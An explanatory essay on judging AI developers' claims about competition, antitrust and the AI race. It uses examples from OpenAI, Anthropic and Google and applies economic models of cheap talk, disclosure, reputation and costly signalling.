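# How to Weigh AI Developers' Claims About Competition and the AI Race

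## What AI developers claim about competition, and what they gain by it

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. In 2026 the best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All of them often talk about their rivals, telling investors, legislators, courts and newspapers how far ahead or behind those rivals are, how much pressure competition puts on them and how crowded their market is.

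People act on what AI developers say about competition. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause", a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because the unreleased models, chips and customer accounts are inside the companies. The companies also stand to gain or lose enormous sums depending on what their listeners conclude. So a forecaster or a regulator has to decide how much each statement should change their view. The first step is to find out exactly what someone claimed, to whom, and what they stood to gain.

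### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim is a statement about how far ahead or behind a rival company or country is. In March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI plan, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in a letter that America still led but that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". His evidence was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the same letter he rated R1 no better than several American models, so his claim was more about the trend than the ranking.

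A race-pressure claim is a statement that competition forces a developer to move faster, or spend less on safety, than it would choose. Anthropic made a clear one in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company's responsible scaling policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, originally included a promise to pause development if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Firstpost that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

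A market-structure claim is about how many real competitors there are, how large their shares are and how easily others can enter. On 2 September 2025 a US court limited how Google may distribute its services and ordered it to share search data with rivals. Mulholland (2025) responded for the company the same day in *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search*: "Competition is intense and people can easily choose the services they want." She said AI had given people so many new ways to find information.

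Speakers freely mix claims about market structure with claims about capability, though they can be right about one and wrong about the other. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank (transcript: *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Within a few sentences, he said that until recently only "three, four, maybe five companies" could produce frontier models, which is about market structure, and that DeepSeek could now go "toe to toe" with them in engineering, which is about capability.

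### Antitrust law and why it shapes the talk

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, exists to stop companies from suppressing competition. Its core in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the textbook case is rivals fixing a price together. Section 2 forbids monopolisation, which means winning or keeping monopoly power by shutting rivals out rather than by offering something better. Being very large is legal, so a court has to decide what the market is, whether the company has power over it, and whether the company got or kept that power by improper means. To decide whether a company has that power, judges look at its market share and at barriers that keep newcomers out. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains that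 the court in the search case relied on both. The Clayton Act lets the authorities block mergers that would substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these laws, and states and private companies can also sue.

Antitrust cases often depend on how broadly a court defines the market. Google has a huge share of the search engine market but a smaller share of all the ways people find information, including chatbots. A company under antitrust scrutiny therefore has a reason to see many rivals. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI industry. AI developers can also be sued over alleged agreements with competitors. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a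 suit that accuses those four companies of coordinating a slowdown.

### One company, six audiences

AI developers want different audiences to believe different things about competition, depending on what each audience is about to decide. OpenAI is a good example because it is raising money, lobbying, hiring and fighting an antitrust suit at the same time.

| Audience | What this audience decides | The belief that helps OpenAI |
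|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to buy in, and at what price | We lead, and our lead will last |
| Antitrust officials and courts | Whether OpenAI has monopoly power | Rivals are everywhere and users leave easily |
| Legislators and the White House | Which rules to impose or lift, what to subsidise | A foreign rival is close behind |
| Customers | Which model to build their products on | Our model is the best and will stay so, and you will never be trapped |
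| Recruits | Where to work | The important work happens here, and the outcome is still open |
| Rivals | Whether to speed up or hold back | We will match any sprint, and slow down only if you do |

The entries for customers and recruits are inferences from what those people have to decide, but the investor row is based on a document. In April 2026, after Anthropic had announced a more powerful model named Mythos, OpenAI sent some of its investors a note saying it had an advantage in computing capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, gives the note's subject line, "Compute is the ballgame", and its figures. OpenAI put its own capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, with 30 planned by 2030. It estimated Anthropic's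 at 1.4 in 2025, rising to 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI told the investors that "scale is now a real differentiator."

Now read that last sentence as an antitrust lawyer would. If scale sets the winners apart, and scale costs what data centers cost, then newcomers can't easily get in, and a barrier to entry is just what a plaintiff needs to show. OpenAI has such a plaintiff. Musk's companies X and xAI sued it and Apple in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI holds 80 percent of the market for generative AI chatbots, as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports. The judge refused that November to dismiss the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). In that courtroom OpenAI does better if the market looks crowded. (The 80 percent figure deserves the same suspicion, of course. xAI sells a competing chatbot.)

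Developers addressing the White House benefit from a different belief, that a rival is close behind. In the letter where Lehane described a narrowing lead, he also asked for relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, liability protections, the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and government support for infrastructure. A close rival is an argument for granting each of these requests.

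None of this proves that OpenAI tells each audience a different story, because it can have a growing lead over Anthropic in computing capacity while America has a shrinking lead over China in models. Showing a contradiction requires two statements about the same rival, on the same measure, from about the same date. The comparison should also include what the company does. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember quoted by Axios, complained that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

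Officials also worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribes. A large company may sincerely welcome strict rules, knowing that it can pay for compliance staff and a start-up can't, and the rules then keep competitors out. This suspicion surfaced in 2026, when developers sought an antitrust exemption, which is permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid, so that they could slow down together. Law360 reported the Trump administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and the exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs,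 Antitrust Shield*.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, but critics can call any request about regulation self-serving. They could say so when OpenAI asked in 2025 for relief from state rules, and also when developers asked in 2026 for more rules. The accusation alone is therefore no help in separating good requests from bad ones, which has to be done by looking at what the particular rule would do to newcomers.

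A developer can also have conflicting interests in what it tells a single audience. In its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic wants to convince investors that it will win, but it also has to warn them of what could go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted nearly 70,000 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic's risk factors include the admission that model capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The two readings are compatible because Mills compared the filing with those of other companies, where it looks extreme, while Mowshowitz has followed Anthropic for years, and the filing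 may well look tame next to what the company usually says.

The claim that no developer can slow down alone can also either help or hurt the developer making it. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, but neither can. Both are also preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason to keep going however sincere their worries. The claim may reassure an investor but sound like a confession to a recruit who cares about safety. Anyone who considers only one of these effects will misjudge the developer's interest in making the claim.

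### A record for each statement

The practical remedy is to record seven things about every statement before arguing about it: the speaker, the audience, the date, the exact claim, what would show it to be false, what the speaker gains if people believe it, and what the speaker loses if it is exposed as false. The date matters because a lead in this industry can vanish in a few months. The gain is often easy to find, since companies tend to make the claim and the request in the same document, as OpenAI did.

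The proposition is harder to record than the speaker, audience or date. Take "competition is fierce", a claim nobody could ever show to be false. Amodei made nearly that claim at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025, to an audience of about 150 people in the hall and 350 online with an interest in foreign policy. The Council's president, Michael Froman, had told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission marketing. Amodei replied that the company had paid for years of research into the inner workings of AI models, which had no commercial value at first, amid "fierce commercial competition". A listener could understand that phrase in at least two ways.

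| Entry | Read as a market-structure claim | Read as a race-pressure claim |
|---|---|---|
| Exact proposition | In early 2025 a business using Claude could switch within a month to at least two other developers' models of similar quality, at no higher price | Between 2021 and early 2025 Anthropic at least once released a model sooner, or gave safety work less, than it had planned, because of a rival |
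| What would show it false | Outside tests find fewer than two comparable models, or businesses that tried to switch needed far longer | Internal plans, budgets and release dates show no such change |
| Gain if believed | Anthropic looks like one contender among several, and its spending on research looks like a sacrifice | Listeners blame the race, and not the company, for any corner it cuts |
| Cost if exposed | Some embarrassment; more if a court or regulator had relied on it | Loss of trust among staff and officials who had accepted the excuse |

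Amodei's own examples support the first proposition and count against the second. By his account, Anthropic funded the research throughout and held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months over safety. That delay came just before ChatGPT appeared, when there was much less competition. A listener who took the phrase to mean "competition is fierce, so they have no choice" would have understood nearly the opposite of his point.

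The record keeper chose the thresholds in the table, a month and two other developers, and Amodei never agreed to them. Making a vague claim more precise can attribute to the speaker something they didn't say. A fair rule is to write the weakest version that would still matter to the decision and, where possible, ask the speaker whether they accept it. A refusal is also worth recording, though companies have routine legal reasons for refusing to be precise.

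### Why a motive does not refute a claim

A company's motive for making a claim isn't evidence that the claim is false. Treating it as evidence is an example of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. OpenAI had reasons to write that America's lead was narrowing whether or not it was, so the sentence alone is poor evidence either way. Suppose a reader thought the claim 60 percent likely to be true before opening the letter, and thinks OpenAI would have written the same words in either case. That reader should still think it 60 percent likely afterwards, and shouldn't drop to 30 percent because OpenAI had a motive.

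Google and Meta had the same motive to say they faced strong competition, and they made nearly the same claim, but their antitrust cases had gone differently. Google said that competition was intense after a court had found that "Google is a monopolist". Meta's chief legal officer said in November 2025 that her company "faces fierce competition", as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*, just after Meta had won. Her statement went further than the ruling, which was that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta holds monopoly power now. The FTC is appealing.

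Developers' claims are also worth hearing because an interested party is often the best-informed witness available, and sometimes the only one. Axios pointed out that the people sounding the alarm about the race can see the speed of AI progress better than anyone else, and also have the most to gain from racing on. OpenAI, for example, knows which models it hasn't released, which customers left last quarter and where they went.

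But that advantage is much greater for a company's own affairs than for its rivals'. In the April note to investors, OpenAI could take its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts from its records, but the 1.4 gigawatts it gave for Anthropic was an estimate, and as a competitor it had good reason to guess low.

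## When costless statements can still inform

The investors who read OpenAI's note in April could not check its claim that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Economists call such a claim cheap talk, meaning a message that costs nothing to send, binds no one, and cannot be verified by the receiver.

Costless statements from an interested party can still carry some honest information, because the speaker's and listener's interests usually overlap a little. If the two wanted entirely different things, the statements would be worthless. A developer lobbying Washington, for example, may want officials to think a Chinese rival is somewhat closer than it is, but not to be so alarmed that they take over the developer. Economists have worked out how much honest information this kind of overlap allows.

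### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects both.

Let t be how close a rival is, on a scale from 0 (hopelessly behind) to 1 (level with the leader). The developer knows t, but the official knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the developer, the official makes an estimate, a, and suffers a loss of (a − t)², so the official wants to be right. The developer's loss is (a − t − b)², which is smallest when the official's estimate is too high by b. In this example the bias, b, is 0.05.

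Even with a bias this small, officials can't rely on exact reports. If they took exact figures at face value, a developer who knew that t was 0.40 would report 0.45. Once officials learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would report 0.50, officials would then subtract 0.10, and so on without end.

A coarser code can survive. Suppose the developer says only which of several intervals t lies in. The official's best guess is then the midpoint of that interval. To exaggerate, the developer now has to jump to the next midpoint up, and that may overshoot what it wants. The code holds if, at each boundary between intervals, the developer is exactly torn between the message below and the message above. Write the boundaries as a₁, a₂ and so on (a plain a is still the official's estimate). At the boundary aᵢ the developer would like an estimate of aᵢ + b, so that point must lie halfway between the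 two neighbouring midpoints:

aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

A little rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Adding the intervals up from zero gives aᵢ = i·a₁ + 2i(i − 1)b. The last boundary has to fall at 1 and the first interval needs some length, which means that N intervals fit only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, three intervals fit (the left side is 0.6) and four do not (the left side is 1.2), so the developer has three usable messages. The cuts fall at about 0.13 and 0.47.

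| Message | True closeness | Official's best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Far behind" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Some way behind" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Close" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A developer who knows that t is 0.40 might want officials to think it is 0.45. Saying "close" would lead them to estimate 0.73, while saying "some way behind" would lead them to estimate 0.30. Since 0.30 is nearer to 0.45, the developer truthfully says "some way behind".

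The amount a listener can learn falls quickly as the bias grows. The last column of the next table gives the share of the official's initial uncertainty (the variance of t) that the message removes.

| Bias b | Usable messages | Width of the vaguest message | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 27% |
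| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

From 0.25 upwards not even two intervals fit, and the official learns nothing. (Part of the original proof was faulty. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

A listener can reasonably believe a vague claim from a speaker whose precise claims deserve no belief. When Lehane wrote that America's lead was "not wide", he was about as exact as someone in his position can credibly be in a costless statement. A precise figure would have added nothing, since readers would have had to treat it as another way of saying "close". The economist Jeremy Stein applied the model to the Federal Reserve's statements about future policy and found that they, too, can be credible but never completely precise.

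The intervals also widen in the direction of the bias, so reports of extreme closeness are the least informative. An official who hears "neck and neck" should estimate closeness at 0.73 rather than 1, because every developer whose rival is in the upper half of the scale says the same thing. A report that the rival is "far behind" is much more informative. The pattern reverses when a developer is talking to investors and wants the rival to look distant. The cuts move to 0.53 and 0.87, and "we are far ahead" becomes the message that covers half the scale.

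All this depends on the developer wanting the listener's estimate to be off by only a limited amount. If developers always want the listener to believe more, they all send the same message and nobody learns anything. A quick test for any statement is whether the audience could believe it more strongly than the speaker would want. That is plausible for a lobbyist warning about China. For a company telling investors about its lead, it is hard to think of a lead so large that the company would want investors to doubt it.

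It is also always possible that listeners ignore everything and speakers, knowing this, say anything. Economists call this outcome babbling, and it is bad for both sides. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both parties expect to do better, before the sender learns t, the more intervals the code has. In the worked example, the developer doesn't fool officials on average, because they already allow for its bias. Its average loss is about 0.018, which would fall to 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the exact truth. Developers therefore have their own reason to look for ways to put something at stake when they make a claim.

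There is some reason to expect the best code rather than babbling. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a variant by Ying Chen in which a small proportion of senders are always honest and a small proportion of receivers are always naive. Chen found a single equilibrium, and as those proportions shrink towards zero, it approaches the most informative equilibrium of the game without such players. Most audiences for AI developers surely include a few naive listeners.

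### One statement, two audiences

OpenAI's public statements reach both its investors and the officials who might sue it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) model one message reaching two audiences that will act on it in different ways, in a world with two possible states. Credibility depends on how much the speaker gains or loses with each audience when that audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. In private, the speaker is credible only if, in each state, they gain when that one audience believes the truth. In public, only the speaker's total gain across the two audiences has to be positive in each state.

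Suppose a developer has either a wide lead or a narrow one. Whichever is true, it would like investors to believe the lead is wide and officials to believe it is narrow. These incentives are hypothetical.

| True state | Gain if investors believe the truth | Gain if officials believe the truth | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead is wide | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Lead is narrow | −3 | +4 | +1 |

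In private, this developer tells investors that its lead is wide and officials that it is narrow, whatever the truth, so neither group should believe it. When it speaks to both groups in public, it does best by telling the truth whether the lead is wide or narrow, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants a high bond rating and also wants its union to ask for less, so it is tempted to overstate its finances to the rating agency and understate them to the union.

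Opposite temptations alone, though, do not keep a developer honest. Suppose that winning over investors is worth 5 and winning over officials is worth 4, whatever the true state. The developer's net gain from telling the truth is then +1 when the lead is wide and −1 when it is narrow, so it claims a wide lead every time. For the developer to be honest in both cases, investors must matter more to it when the lead is wide and officials must matter more when it is narrow. That may well hold in AI, since a developer with a close rival has the most use for government help, but someone has to show that it does before readers can take a claim as sincere because it was made in public.

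A second audience can also prevent communication that would have been honest in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and illustrate it with a firm that speaks to investors while a potential competitor listens. If the firm cares mostly about raising money, the competitor can learn something from its public statements. If it cares mostly about scaring the competitor off, neither audience learns anything. OpenAI's April note to investors soon reached the press. Readers should judge such a note as a public statement if the company expected it to leak.

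Speakers sometimes prefer to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay only while there is a fair chance of getting it. The boss keeps both by revealing nothing. A developer is in the same position when its investors already assume it has a wide lead and its regulators already assume the market is crowded, because saying "competition is fierce" changes neither belief.

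In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov tested games of this kind in a laboratory, with one sender and several receivers. More information got through when the game had an honest equilibrium than when it had only a babbling one, and adding another audience clearly changed communication between the sender and the original receiver.

### Asking more than one company

A regulator can consult more than one interested party. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn always gains from the second if the two are biased in opposite directions, but gains nothing from the second if they are biased in the same direction. So when five American companies with the same bias tell Congress that China is close, Congress learns little more than it would from one of them. Developers' biases do sometimes conflict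 on market structure, as in xAI's suit against OpenAI, where the judge learns more from both companies than from either alone.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when the uncertainty has more than one dimension and there is more than one sender, full revelation is possible in nearly all cases, however large the conflict of interest. The receiver asks each sender about the matter on which it has no reason to mislead. For example, a regulator might need to know how crowded the chatbot market is and how close Chinese models are. One company is fighting an antitrust suit and cares only that the regulator thinks the market is crowded. Another is seeking subsidies and cares only about the answer on Chinese models. The regulator should ask the first company about Chinese models and the second about the chatbot market. If the companies are biased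 on both questions, the regulator can look for the combination of the two on which each company's interest matches the regulator's.

This result is fragile. When Lu (2017) required the equilibrium to survive small errors in what the senders observe, full revelation disappeared and the familiar intervals returned. Lu still found it worth consulting several senders, ideally ones with small and opposite biases. AI developers certainly make errors about one another, and their biases are not small. A large company such as OpenAI also has a stake in both of the regulator's questions, so it may be hard to find companies with no stake in the question they are asked.

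### Track records

Developers speak to the same audiences year after year, so a developer that lies now may not be believed later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who must decide whether to trust a speaker whose motives are uncertain. The speaker earns credibility by being accurate. But a speaker with hostile motives also has a reason to be accurate for a while, and then to use that credibility to deceive the listener when enough is at stake.

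A developer might gain more from one false claim than its reputation is worth. Say that being believed is worth $100 million a year to a developer that discounts the future at 10 percent. Its reputation is then worth about $1 billion. A false claim that raised a trillion-dollar valuation by 1 percent would add $10 billion on paper, before counting legal penalties. So a record of accurate product launch dates is weak evidence that a company is telling the truth just before it sells shares, or while it asks for a one-time legal exemption. A better guide is how the company behaved when the stakes were comparable, though a young company may never have faced such stakes.

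Reputation also depends on someone finding out who was right. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) models a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers. After each round, an imperfect signal shows what the sender knew at the time. The prospect of being believed later keeps the sender credible now, but that incentive disappears without the signal. A developer risks its reputation by saying "We will have 30 gigawatts by 2030," which can be checked, but not by saying "competition is fierce," which is too vague to check.

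A developer can change its policy without losing its reputation for honesty, which is different from a reputation for acting in a particular way. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a player who privately learns the payoff from each choice and then announces an intended action before each round. Such a player can act differently from round to round and still keep its word every time. A developer that openly says it won't pause, and doesn't, has been honest. The case is harder if a developer promises to pause under some condition and then drops the promise before the condition arises. It hasn't exactly broken its word, but its next promise will be less credible.

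### When silence is bad news

So far the speaker could say anything. But there is some information a speaker can withhold but can't fake, such as an audited customer count or the result of an outside test. Economists call sharing this kind of information verifiable disclosure. When a speaker could share it but doesn't, listeners can learn something from the silence.

Suppose a developer's lead over its nearest rival is between 0 and 12 months, with every value equally likely. The developer knows its lead and can have an outside tester certify it for free. If investors took silence to mean nothing, they would assume that a silent developer had a lead of 6 months, so every developer with a longer lead would publish. Investors would then assume that those still silent had a lead of 3 months, so developers with leads between 3 and 6 months would publish too. The assumed lead would fall to 1.5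 months, and the process would continue until only a developer with no lead stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman reached this result in 1981, as did Milgrom (1981) independently in *Good News and Bad News*.

The argument rests on two assumptions that matter a great deal for AI. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, sets out both. The first is that the company always has the information and the market knows it does. The second is that disclosure costs nothing.

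Disclosure usually harms the company somewhat, if only because rivals read it too. A second lecture in the course, also titled *Disclosure models* (2025), works through this case. The company publishes only if its news is good enough to outweigh the harm, so silence no longer implies the worst possible news. In the example, if publishing does as much harm as losing 3 months of lead, developers with leads of more than 6 months publish and the rest stay quiet. Investors should then read silence as a lead of about 3 months. If the harm rises to 6 months, nobody publishes, and investors learn nothing from silence.

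A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know its lead. Suppose again that publishing is free, but that half of all developers have never measured their lead and investors can't tell which half. A developer with a short lead can now stay silent and be mistaken for one that hasn't measured. Developers that know their lead is less than about 5 months keep quiet, and investors infer that a silent developer leads by about 5 months on average. They assumed 6 to begin with, so the penalty for silence nearly disappears. Developers often don't know the answer when the question is about a rival, because they have never seen the rival's unreleased models.

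The most serious problem for this industry is that it may be unclear which news is bad. Bond and Zeng (2018) argue that silence can be the safest choice when a company doesn't know what its audience would like to hear. A certified 12-month lead would please OpenAI's investors but also help the lawyers suing it, so OpenAI's silence could mean that its lead is embarrassingly small or large. Bond and Zeng also cite a study in which restaurants with the very highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while those rated slightly lower did, to distinguish themselves from the rest. Similarly, a company that everyone already believes is the leader may see no need to prove it.

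Silence deserves suspicion when a listener knows that the company has the figure, when publishing it would reveal little sensitive information, and when it is clear which answer would hurt the company. A developer that tells a legislature it spends heavily on safety, but won't say what share of its computing goes to safety, comes close to meeting all three conditions, while a developer that won't discuss an unreleased model meets perhaps one.

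### What people do in the laboratory

Real people are more honest than the Crawford–Sobel model allows, and more credulous about silence than the unravelling argument allows.

Cai and Wang (2006) had volunteers play the cheap-talk game. The sender saw which of five values was true and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. Their paper, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, reports average payoffs very close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But the senders' messages revealed more about the true value than the theory permits, so it was reasonable for receivers to rely on them more, as they did.

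This finding has held up. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran a similar game with Taiwanese subjects and again found that messages revealed more than theory predicts, though behaviour was closer to theory when they cut the game from five states to three. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such experiments. People share less as their interests diverge, as theory predicts, but the neat intervals in the theory rarely appear. Senders instead add something to the true value.

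Hsieh and Wang sorted their subjects by how many steps ahead they think. The simplest senders tell the truth. Senders at the next level expect to be believed, so they add their bias to the report. More careful receivers subtract that bias, and so on, through the same reasoning that made exact reports collapse in the model. Most people stop after the early steps, so a listener who has a fair idea of where the speaker stopped can subtract the right amount. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone weighing AI developers' claims, but laboratory volunteers play for small sums without advisers. A company's letter to the White House passes through lawyers and lobbyists who think about audiences for a living and probably reason more steps ahead.

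The best evidence on silence comes from an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021). The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The sender earned more the higher the receiver guessed, and the receiver earned more the closer the guess was to the number. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom did, silence would mean 1. A receiver who thought silence carried no information would guess 3.

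Senders showed the favourable numbers and hid the unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough, and guessed too high when they saw nothing. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately, and the higher they expected the guesses to be, the more they hid. An earlier version of the work, also called *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, offers this as the reason businesses disclose so much less than the theory predicts.

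The mistake showed up when receivers lacked repeated feedback. That should worry anyone listening to AI developers, because a legislator who hears nothing about a company's safety budget may never learn the figure. A VoxEU column on this research concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. A regulator could do this cheaply by asking every developer the same question and publishing which ones declined to answer.

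### Where AI developers do not fit

The sender in these models knows the truth. A developer knows its own affairs but has to guess at its rivals', so its claim about a competitor can be wrong even when it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Staff who spend their days worrying about a rival may sincerely overrate it. Readers who adjust the claim only for the developer's self-interest won't correct that error.

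The model also assumes that the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. With AI developers neither is obvious, because the same claim can reassure investors and alarm recruits. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the receiver is unsure how biased the sender is. An unbiased sender can then report low values of t exactly, but not high ones. In the lobbying example, an honest developer can convince officials that China is far behind. When China is close, the developer can't convey exactly how close, because a biased developer would say the same thing, and that is a real loss if the warning is true.

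*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a sender's talk can become less informative when the receiver has information of their own. Exaggeration sways such a receiver less, so the sender can exaggerate more. In that model, however, the sender can't see the receiver's evidence. AI developers can read public benchmarks, and they know that a claim that contradicts them will look silly.

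Some of what developers say can also have consequences for them. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, while a chief executive's remark on a podcast usually carries no penalty, so the interval model fits the podcast remark much better than the prospectus.

Finally, these models assume that t doesn't change in response to what people say about it. But how close a rival is depends partly on what everyone believes. If officials accept that China is about to catch up, they may loosen rules and subsidise data centers, Chinese officials may respond in kind, and two years later the race may be as close as the developers said it was. Anyone who checked the claim at that point would credit the developers with an accurate forecast, even though the claim had helped make itself true.

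## Statements and commitments that cost something if false

A developer can go beyond cheap talk by putting something at stake. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning an action or commitment that is informative because it would hurt the sender more if the message were false. Despite the name, expense alone does not make a gesture a costly signal.

### Expense alone proves nothing

The condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In its example, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. One group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. Education of level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose employers pay 2 to applicants with education of at least y* and 1 to the rest, so that reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't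 reach y* if it is more than 1, and the more productive workers will if y*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, no threshold would sort them, because either everyone would reach it or nobody would.

Now take two AI developers, one careful about safety and one careless. Each would gain $500 million if officials thought it careful, say through lighter regulation. (All the figures are invented.)

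| Act | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endow a university safety institute | $200 million | $200 million | Both |
| Let outside inspectors look at everything and publish what they find | $200 million | $900 million | Only the careful one |

Officials can't learn from the donation which developer is careful, and changing its size doesn't help, because both developers would still give $400 million and neither would give $600 million. The inspection works because the careless developer would have to spend another $700 million to hide its problems from the inspectors. It would work just as well if it were free for the careful developer. In general, a signal only has to cost a liar more than the lie is worth.

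The inspection's usefulness also depends on how much a good reputation is worth. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats calls for accountability from governments and campaigners as signals themselves, which change how companies behave. If such calls doubled the value of a good reputation to $1 billion, it would be worthwhile for the careless developer to pay to hide its problems, and the inspection would no longer distinguish the two developers.

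Signalling can also leave honest senders worse off. If Spence's two groups are equally large and nobody can signal, employers pay everyone 1.5. If employers instead require 1.5 units of education for the higher wage, the productive workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, leaving them with 1.25. A careful AI developer may likewise spend heavily to prove something that a cheap official inspection could have shown.

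Claims about competition can also meet Spence's condition. If a developer says that its customers can easily leave and then halves its prices, the cut is some evidence for the claim, because a company with captive customers would give up more profit by cutting prices than a company about to lose them. The cut is much weaker evidence if the cost of running the models has also halved.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

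In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a state's leader to show that a threat or promise is serious. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. A leader who keeps the commitment faces no such punishment. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that real leaders don't always behave this way, and did not resolve why.

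An AI developer that spends $1 billion on safety research has sunk a cost that it can't recover even if it keeps its word. It could instead tie its hands by signing a contract to pay $1 billion if it releases a model that failed an outside test. An honest developer should prefer the contract, because it pays nothing as long as it keeps its word.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek pointed out that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four mechanisms. In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in a brief, *Decoding Intentions*.

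| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

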